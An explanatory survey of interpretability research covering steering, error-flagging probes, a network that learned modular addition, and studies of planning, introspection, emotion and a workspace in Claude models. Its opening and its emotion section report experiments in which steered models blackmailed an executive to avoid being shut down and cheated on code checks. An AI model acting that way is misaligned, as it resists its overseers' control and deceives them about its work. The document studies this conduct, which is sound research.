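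The same idea applies to misconduct. The researchers found several features related to desperation and amplified them in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature led the model to blackmail, and it was the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation. The others connected to features for discussing desperation. This fits the finding of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) that the best steering directions come from moments when a model is about to perform a behaviour, rather than from text in which the behaviour merely appears.

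Steering can also fail because a single direction encodes several things at once. In Liu's medical questions, 88% of the direction for a failure was shared with a general direction separating wrong answers from right ones. Removing the failure direction cut accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu suggests that the model's reasoning also depends on this direction, so steering disturbs the reasoning it is meant to repair. The direction for refusal overlapped very little with the others, which may be why refusal is easy to steer, though this explanation rests on a comparison of only two cases.

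More flexible interventions sometimes do better. Liu trained a small network to adjust the activations, which raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along one direction never reliably changed how models handled an error in their reasoning, but a strong change along eight directions altered their handling in 14 of 57 cases of one type. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports no consistent gain on arithmetic from steering, even along largely stable directions. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed Pythia models through training and found that steering guided by a probe had a negligible benefit early on and a larger one later.

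The clearest success was with the same Qwen model that did badly at triage. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had it carry out tasks on websites by choosing from a list of possible actions. In 32.6% of steps, it output an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page did not have. Steering along a probe's direction fixed 85% of these errors and spoiled 7% of valid actions. The share of errors fixed fell to 58% when the researchers changed only the layout of the list. Doubling the steering strength fixed nothing and spoiled 97% of valid actions. An action counted as fixed if it existed on the page, even if it was useless for the task.

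An apparent correction can also be spurious. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about vertical positions in pictures. An intervention on its activations raised accuracy from 58.5% to 79%, but accuracy rose by 19.1 points even when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey one. The intervention had therefore not made the model use the picture, although the accuracy gain alone would have suggested a successful repair.

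### Steering compared with prompting

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to prompt it. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, models had to work a concept such as baseball into their answers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that telling them to do so was much more effective than using sparse autoencoder features. Jørgensen and Hansen think the benchmark underestimated the features. When they chose features with the help of labelled texts and set the strength for each one separately, steering improved a great deal, though prompting was still better.

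Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found that how well steering compares with prompting depends on how precise the goal is. They gave each answer a score from 0 to 4 that combined how well it expressed a concept, followed the instruction and read as English. On a Gemma model, prompting averaged 3.1 and three steering methods averaged between 1.1 and 2.6. For a broad goal, such as sounding more independent, the best steering method scored 2.94, about the same as prompting. For an exact goal, such as using the word "self-authored", the three steering methods scored between 0.05 and 1.72, while prompting stayed at around 3.

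Part of the reason may be that a prompt affects some words strongly and others hardly at all, while ordinary steering pushes on all of them. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a steering method to imitate this pattern, and it compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

These benchmarks favour prompting because they test things that models are trained to do on request. But people need control most when a model does not follow instructions. Karvonen and Marks had told their models not to discriminate, and the prompt in the website study included an instruction in capital letters not to use actions that were not on the list. In both cases the instruction failed and a change to the activations worked. It is therefore sensible to try prompting first and to consider steering for the failures that remain. Both may fail, as they did on the medical errors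 that Liu studied, where none of ten changes to the prompt reliably helped.

### When to detect the error and call a person

A probe that cannot correct a model can still flag answers for a person to check, as Basu and colleagues suggest doing with theirs. A probe can serve this purpose whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 60 are hazards, the same proportion as in the study's real messages. If the model misses 27% of hazards, as Qwen did with the better scoring program, it misses about 16. Steering that fixes 24% of misses would recover about four of them. Now suppose an alarm catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages. If it works as well on the hazards the model misses, nurses would see about 14 of those 16. They would have to read 148 flagged messages, 94 of them harmless. That seems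 worthwhile for a clinic, and the nurses would know which patients to call.

Liu's probe was a much weaker alarm, predicting whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.610. When the model declined the 40% of questions the probe rated most likely to be answered wrongly, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on all the questions. Asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.635 but also made its answers worse. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on all the questions to 72.7%, but took ten times as much computation. A probe is therefore useful mainly because it needs little computation, and a clinic should compare it with methods that need no access to the model's internals.

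Detection and review are better when the right answer depends on the case, a mistake is serious, and a qualified person has time to decide. That person should judge the case from scratch, because Ghassemi and colleagues worry that an explanation can make a wrong diagnosis look reasonable. An agent that takes thousands of actions an hour leaves no time for this, though ordinary software can check whether an action is on a list. Review also works poorly against the bias in the hiring study. Each decision came with a plausible reason that did not mention race, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared many similar CVs. Changing the model was better in that case, because a recruiter who read one flagged application would have found nothing to correct.

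## Emergent cognition and the case of a network that learned to add

The scientific argument for interpretability is that an explanation of how a network solves a problem can teach people something about problem-solving, even if nobody uses it to steer the network. This is a lower requirement than the one for accountability, where an explanation has to help someone judge a company or repair a model.

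*Emergent cognition* means internal processes, such as planning, that training produced without anyone specifying them. A conventional chess program looks several moves ahead because its programmers wrote code to do so. A language model would show emergent cognition if developers trained it only to predict the next word, but it worked out the end of a sentence before beginning it.

Researchers also call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly as models get larger or train for longer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, point out that such claims depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a smaller model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, and a larger one 95%. If the errors are independent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 11% to 60%, a much larger jump than the improvement on each digit. A process that nobody specified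 counts as emergent cognition whether it develops suddenly or slowly.

Emergent cognition does not imply consciousness. Researchers can test whether a model plans by altering the supposed plan and watching the output, but the result would be the same whether or not the model had experiences.

Nobody specifies these processes, so researchers have to discover them, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to natural science. Researchers can't identify a process from a network's behaviour alone, because different processes can give the same answers. A child who adds 27 and 38 by carrying a one and a child who remembers the answer from yesterday both say 65. It is hard to tell which process took place in a brain, but researchers can record and change every number involved in a network's computation. Sharkey and colleagues hope that such work will reveal new laws governing "the mechanisms of minds".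 This also assumes that some of these processes are enough like thinking for the lessons to apply to minds.

### A sudden improvement

The clearest case is a small network that learned *modular addition*, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113 and a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes before 6.

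The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

### Adding with angles

The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. With p = 7, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. The number at 102.9 degrees is 2, which is the right answer, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

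The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer c by how close it lies to this position, using cos(2π(a + b − c)/p), where 2π is a full turn. The score equals 1 for the right answer and falls as c moves away from it around the circle. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well, so the network uses several circles, each with its own *frequency* k. At frequency k, every number sits k times as far round as it does at frequency 1. Ignoring the weight the network gives each frequency, the total score for c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the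 frequencies.

| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers. With two, the gap is 1.60, because 1 and 3 are close to 2 on the first circle but not on the second. Adding k = 3 would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5. For p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

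### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased, which suggested circles but did not prove that the network used them to add. They then examined the weights that turn the last neurons' activations into scores. These weights use almost nothing except ten directions in the activations, two for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the combined angle accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations. The formula for the total score, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

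Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Keeping only the key frequencies in the scores cut the error by 70%, so what the explanation leaves out was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The key frequencies were therefore both sufficient and necessary, and because there were only 12,769 possible inputs, the researchers could check this on practically all of them.

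### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised, and removing the key frequencies hardly hurt its performance. Between 1,400 and 9,400, its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on those frequencies, although it still did badly on unseen pairs. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. *Weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights, seems to have caused this. The circles need smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favoured them. Without weight decay or some similar rule,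 the networks never made the jump.

The sudden improvement thus followed thousands of steps of gradual change that accuracy on unseen pairs did not reveal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to argue that interpretability can explain how networks learn as well as how they work. This kind of analysis is limited as a warning system because the researchers had to know which frequencies the finished network would use, and even then they could not predict when the jump would come.

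Researchers now understand fairly well why circles appear in a simpler network. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that happens to start out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate, because it grows exponentially faster than the others. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels when many neurons with the same frequency contribute. Nobody specified the circles, but researchers can derive them from the task, the architecture, the training rule and the random starting weights.

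### A second way to add

Zhong and colleagues trained similar transformers with p = 59 and found that a small design change seemed to produce a different algorithm. They named the method described above the *Clock*. Attention, a component of a transformer, controls how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. When the researchers fixed these contributions in advance, the network still put the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. They called this method the *Pizza*, because the midpoint falls inside the circle and the network must identify which slice contains the midpoint.

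When the two numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint lies near the centre, so it is hard to tell which slice it belongs to. The formula multiplies the Clock's score at each frequency by the absolute value of cos(πk(a − b)/p), which shrinks towards zero for such pairs. The table shows four sums whose answer is 2 when p = 7 and k = 1.

| Sum | Clock: right answer, nearest rival | Pizza: right answer, nearest rival |
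|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00, 0.62 | 1.00, 0.62 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.39 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.22, 0.14 |

A second circle also helps here. At k = 2, the numbers 6 and 3 are neighbours, and the right answer scores 0.90. Zhong and colleagues' altered network got 32.8% of sums right when they left it only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they left it three.

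Both networks were perfectly accurate when intact, so researchers had to look at their scores rather than their answers to tell which method each used. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the altered network's scores, and the Clock formula for only 75%. Behaviour can therefore help researchers tell two processes apart if they look beyond the final answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the field draws too sharp a line between behaviour and mechanism, and that edge cases and patterns of breakdown can show researchers which mechanism to look for.

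Neither method covers every network. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, passed their strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the paper left for later study. The Pizza account also had a gap because, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, Zhong and colleagues had checked what one layer produced for every input but not how.

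### Are these really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The designs supposed to produce Clocks and those supposed to produce Pizzas formed nearly identical patterns in their first layer of neurons, and both matched the Pizza. A network that Zhong's team had published as an example of a Clock also matched the Pizza. Much of the earlier explanation still holds, including the circles and the way the network combines several frequencies to pick an answer, but the account of the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers, changes.

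McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both methods as versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The circles work in a similar way. In the example of 5 + 4, the first circle gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both. The networks' version is approximate because each circle favours a range of answers without strictly excluding the rest. McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of p across several network designs, which is a modest example of the kind of law Sharkey and colleagues hope for.

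Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to AI. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, here addition modulo p. The *algorithmic* level is how it represents the numbers and the steps it takes. The *implementation* level is how the weights and neurons carry out those steps. Clock and Pizza differ at the algorithmic level, but a less detailed description at that level covers both.

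Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing up a network is the true one, and that the best choice depends on what researchers want to explain or change. Some descriptions are still better than others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats an explanation of a computation as a causal claim, which must imply what would have happened if something had been different. The Clock formula predicts that a right answer's score will not depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The Chinese remainder account makes no such prediction, so it fits more networks but gives less information about each. For learning about cognition in general, the less detailed description is more useful, because a brain has no attention layers and could share only the broader method with the network.

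### The microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that full access to a system leads to understanding it. Jonas and Kording used standard neuroscience methods to study the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early computers. They had a complete wiring diagram and a simulation that recorded all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods had found the right answer.

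The researchers removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 made no difference. A few others stopped only one game. Transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that one was specialized for Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they did not directly control it. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were side effects of the computation. A statistical summary of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock signal but gave little idea of how the chip processes information. None of the methods revealed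 what an engineering student learns about the chip, such as how it fetches an instruction, decodes it and stores the result.

The usual reply is that researchers can intervene on networks in ways they cannot on brains, and can check their explanations against a *ground truth*, an answer they know independently. This reply fails on its own, because Jonas and Kording could alter any transistor and knew how the chip worked.

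The study of modular addition succeeded with the same kind of access partly because the network did only one thing, whereas starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Nanda and colleagues also had a definite hypothesis, so they could remove exactly what should matter if it was correct, whereas a researcher who removes parts one by one learns only which ones the system needs. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues for a coordinated research strategy rather than reliance on individual methods.

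Researchers needed the right mathematics to find the hypothesis. Jonas and Kording thought that someone with a good grasp of binary numbers could look for an adding circuit in the chip. Modular multiplication shows how much the choice of mathematics matters in networks. Researchers had analysed it with the mathematics that suits addition and found many frequencies with no clear pattern, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from the analysis. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 after subtracting multiples of 7. The number 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 5 × 4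 = 20 and 20 − 14 = 6. When the network is analysed in terms of these exponents, its frequencies are few and clear.

Networks have advantages over both the chip and the brain. Researchers can train the same design hundreds of times to see which results recur, and save every stage of its learning. They can also plant a process in a network and test whether their methods find it, as in the game with the hidden objective. Jonas and Kording similarly recommend testing methods on a system people already understand before trusting them on a brain.

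### From addition to thinking

The adding network is a counterexample to the idea that a sudden gain in ability must come from an equally sudden change inside the network. It also shows that training can produce an orderly procedure that nobody specified, and that people can recover it in detail. It is much weaker evidence that such procedures resemble thinking. The network has one task and fewer than 13,000 possible inputs, and a pocket calculator, which nobody considers a mind, can also add.

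A larger network may not add in the same way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that a Llama language model does not seem to rely on a circular representation specific to months when asked what month comes six months after August.

Language models do things that look more like thinking than addition does, but they are less independent of human minds. The adding network was trained only on symbols and sums, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. If a language model turned out to plan as people do, the reason might be that any intelligent system has to plan that way, or that the model learned the habit from human text. Comparing brains with language models won't show which explanation is right unless researchers also find out how the model came to plan, for instance by changing its training data.

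## What has been found inside large language models

Since 2025, Anthropic has published four studies that describe processes inside its Claude models in psychological terms (planning, introspection, emotion and conscious access). Such a study can support up to three claims: that the model contains a certain representation, that the representation affects what the model does, and that the process is similar enough to its human counterpart to justify using the same word. Because one researcher, Jack Lindsey, worked on all four studies and outsiders cannot record Claude's activations, the main independent check is whether other teams find the same things in open models.

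### Planning a rhyme

A model that writes one word at a time could produce a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could start the second line without a plan and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to improvise. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

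To trace how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers built a stand-in for it that used 30 million features in place of neurons, and drew an attribution graph of how those features influenced one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there in the original model, it wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, changing the middle of the line to fit. Steering at other positions had no effect. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

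A rival explanation is that these features only make a word more likely once the model reaches a place where it fits. That would explain the change in the last word but not the changes earlier in the line. The insertions are weaker evidence than the suppression because they often spoiled the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". The insertions show that the model can write towards a word someone else has chosen, but it is the suppression experiment that shows it was using a word of its own.

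Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, got a similar result in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different method. The model was going to end a line with "the coming fight". When they replaced its representation of "fight" with one of "light", it wrote "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

It seems fair to call this planning in a modest sense, because the model represents an end point, holds more than one candidate for it, and adjusts earlier words to reach it. The experiments do not show that it compares whole lines or abandons a plan that is going badly. Lindsey's team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model had not planned the rest or because their method missed the features. They also estimate that their graphs gave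 satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A model's report that it is thinking about the sea may describe its internal state or just repeat the kind of thing people say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the insertion and named the concept in about 20% of trials, even with the best settings.

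*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, reports a moderate detection rate and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The false-alarm rate matters because a model that always answered yes would detect every insertion. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role it had learned in later training, which suggests that the ability comes mostly from that training.

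The absence of false alarms rules out a habit of answering yes, but the model might still be detecting only that something is wrong, without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found evidence that this happens. The models could detect an insertion even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Wrong guesses also came sooner than right ones.

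Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the inserted direction simply pushes the model to write the word. They inserted a concept, such as lightning, while Sonnet 4.5 read the question. The model named the concept in most trials, but the insertion did not make it write "lightning" before the point in its answer where it reported what it had detected. The direction therefore affected the report without making the model write the word throughout its answer.

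A small model can also learn to report inserted concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights that researchers trained to do this. It correctly named a volcano, a concept they had never inserted during training. This shows that training can produce accurate reports of inserted concepts in general, but not that ordinary models accurately report their own unaltered states.

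Ordinary self-reports can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But according to Lindsey and colleagues, it had used two parallel routes, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that it ended in 5. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. "Introspection" therefore fits the inserted concepts only in a narrow sense, because the ability to sometimes report a state that affects the model did not extend to how it adds two numbers.

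### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated whether apparent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 involve anything more than emotional words. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling it. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, because these were likely to reflect something other than emotion.

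The resulting directions responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, activations along several directions varied with the dose, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The directions also affected which activities the model preferred. The researchers ranked 64 activities on the Elo scale used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose it 77% of the time over an activity it had previously rated equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

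Steering the model along emotion directions changed how often it misbehaved. In one test, the model played an assistant that learned from company emails that an executive was about to wipe it, and that he was having an affair. Strengthening the "desperate" direction by 5% of the usual size of an activation led the model to blackmail him in 72% of trials. Weakening it by the same amount, or strengthening "calm", reduced the rate to zero. In another test, the model had to write code for checks it could not pass honestly. Raising the "desperate" direction from strongly suppressed to strongly amplified increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. Sometimes the steering made the model cheat without any sign of emotion in what it wrote.

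These experiments are good evidence that the representations exist and affect behaviour. Opposite changes had opposite effects, which a general disturbance of the model would not explain. A simple scale from good to bad mood would not explain the results either, because strengthening "happy" and strengthening "sad" each made blackmail less common.

It is less clear that the model was desperate. It had learned from a great deal of fiction in which desperate people do extreme things, so steering may have made it continue such a story. Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to one of its characters, and they found that the model uses the same directions for other characters too. They also found no persistent emotional state of the assistant in the activations, though the model could track one by looking back at earlier text. The direction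 may also combine several things, since only one of the desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 led to blackmail.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* for behaviour that is modelled on how people act when emotional and is driven by the model's internal representations of emotion. They stress that such behaviour does not imply any subjective experience of emotion.

### A small workspace in a large model

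People are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. They can describe a plan for dinner but not how they keep their balance. *Global workspace theory* explains this by proposing that many specialised processes run in parallel, and that a few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace where all the processes can use them. *Access consciousness* means that information is available in this way for reasoning, report and the control of action. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, and philosophers disagree about whether it is anything more than access. Gurnee and colleagues looked for access consciousness in language models and took no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

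The researchers began by looking for representations that a model could put into words. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the chance of each word appearing, either next or later in the text, and averages this over a thousand texts. Suppose a nudge along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three texts, and a nudge along another changes it by +6, −3 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates "spider" with the first direction but not with the second, which promoted the word in only one text. *J-space* is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can account for. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

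Sonnet 4.5 used the J-space for intermediate steps in its reasoning as well as for choosing its next word. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model answered 6. In a set of 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time.

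Other experiments showed which tasks depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions throughout the relevant layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero, but had little effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive. Anthropic describes the altered model as still able to converse normally but lacking its higher cognitive functions.

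The lens selects directions for their influence on words, so it is not surprising that they influence words. The researchers therefore built representations of the intermediate steps without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. This is good evidence that the small part inside the J-space has a special role in reasoning.

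Whether it amounts to a workspace is more doubtful. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, agree that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report. But they think it has not been shown that these representations form one connected system, with shared rules for what enters it and what happens next. Representations useful for arithmetic, for instance, might be available through a different mechanism from those useful for fiction. The theory also describes a workspace that connects specialised modules, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of modules.

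### Attempts on an open model

Neel Nanda and two colleagues used an advance draft of the study to repeat parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on concepts shared between languages. Swapping directions had only a weak effect on which item the model named from a category, and they had moderate success in getting it to represent a concept internally while writing something else.

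The results were less convincing for questions with an intermediate step, because swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy. The direction for Paris may be roughly the direction for France plus one for capital cities. If so, replacing France with another country would also shift the answer directly, even if the model had not reasoned in two steps. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model worked out the step first.

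The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks his team's mistakes or the model's weaker abilities could explain this. Still, the evidence that language models plan their rhymes comes mainly from Claude. Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, which the lens captures imperfectly. He declined to judge whether this memory resembles a global workspace and called that the least interesting of the paper's claims.

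### Do the psychological words help?

The argument against these words is that they imply more than the experiments establish. Someone who reads that a model acted out of desperation will probably imagine distress, which usually lasts, involves the body and feels bad. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting state and did not find one, and their method cannot test for the feeling. People who only hear the word may not see a disclaimer about experience in the paper. The researchers also partly chose the label. They found the direction by asking for stories about desperate people. If they had asked for stories about people with nothing to lose, they might have found much the same direction and given it a less emotional name.

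Anthropic replies that it may sometimes be useful to reason about models as if they had emotions, even if they feel nothing. The strongest support for this is that human concepts help people predict details that a neutral label such as "direction 47" would not. For example, moderate anger made blackmail more common, but extreme anger made it less common because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Someone familiar with human anger might have predicted this. But a model trained on stories about angry people would be expected to behave this way whether or not it had anything like anger, so a correct prediction is not evidence that the model feels anything.

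The word "workspace" has also led to new predictions. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, proposed adapting tests they use on people. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe one that the Anthropic team tried. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to either name the country or avoid naming it. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often. This resembles how people need conscious control to hold back an automatic response.

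The comparison fails in other ways. A brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each word it writes. It can continue a train of thought beyond that pass only by writing words and reading them back. The model also has no body and keeps no lasting memory of a conversation.

How much these differences matter depends on what consciousness is. Dehaene and Naccache think that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, and that Claude already has many of the ingredients. They are not neutral, because the result supports their own theory. Butlin and his colleagues consider the study the strongest evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but are still highly uncertain about subjective experience. They point out that workspace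 theory was designed to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others. It therefore doesn't have to cover features that conscious and unconscious brain processes share, such as living cells, and a model may lack a shared feature that is essential to consciousness.

Sonnet 4.5's descriptions of its own experiences do not establish whether it has any. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions in the J-space, the model described its experiences in a more detached, mechanical way. Its description of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, which it could do without having experiences itself.

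### What cognitive science has learned

The workspace study is the most likely to have taught cognitive scientists something about minds in general. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this way of organising information is not an accident of biology, since it also arose, without being designed, in a system with no living cells or recurrent loops. If so, any system that must reuse intermediate results in many tasks may tend to develop something similar.

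Part of this conclusion is sound, because a single example can refute a claim of impossibility. Claude shows that a system can keep a few concepts available for flexible reasoning and report without the brain's loops. A theorist who considers the loops essential to consciousness must now explain what they contribute beyond these abilities. The study also found that the workspace was present before the model learned to play an assistant, but its contents reflected no consistent point of view until afterwards. In people, a workspace and a point of view nearly always occur together.

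The evidence that minds in general tend towards a workspace is much weaker, because Claude and Qwen have similar architectures and may both have learned this organisation from human text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models able to generate images should develop a visual part of the workspace, a prediction that would help to test their account.

The emotion study has the same problem to a greater degree, because the emotion concepts themselves probably came from human writing. Stanford's Luo Lab says it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains, but it thinks neuroscientists can learn from the process of analysing a system whose every part they can inspect.

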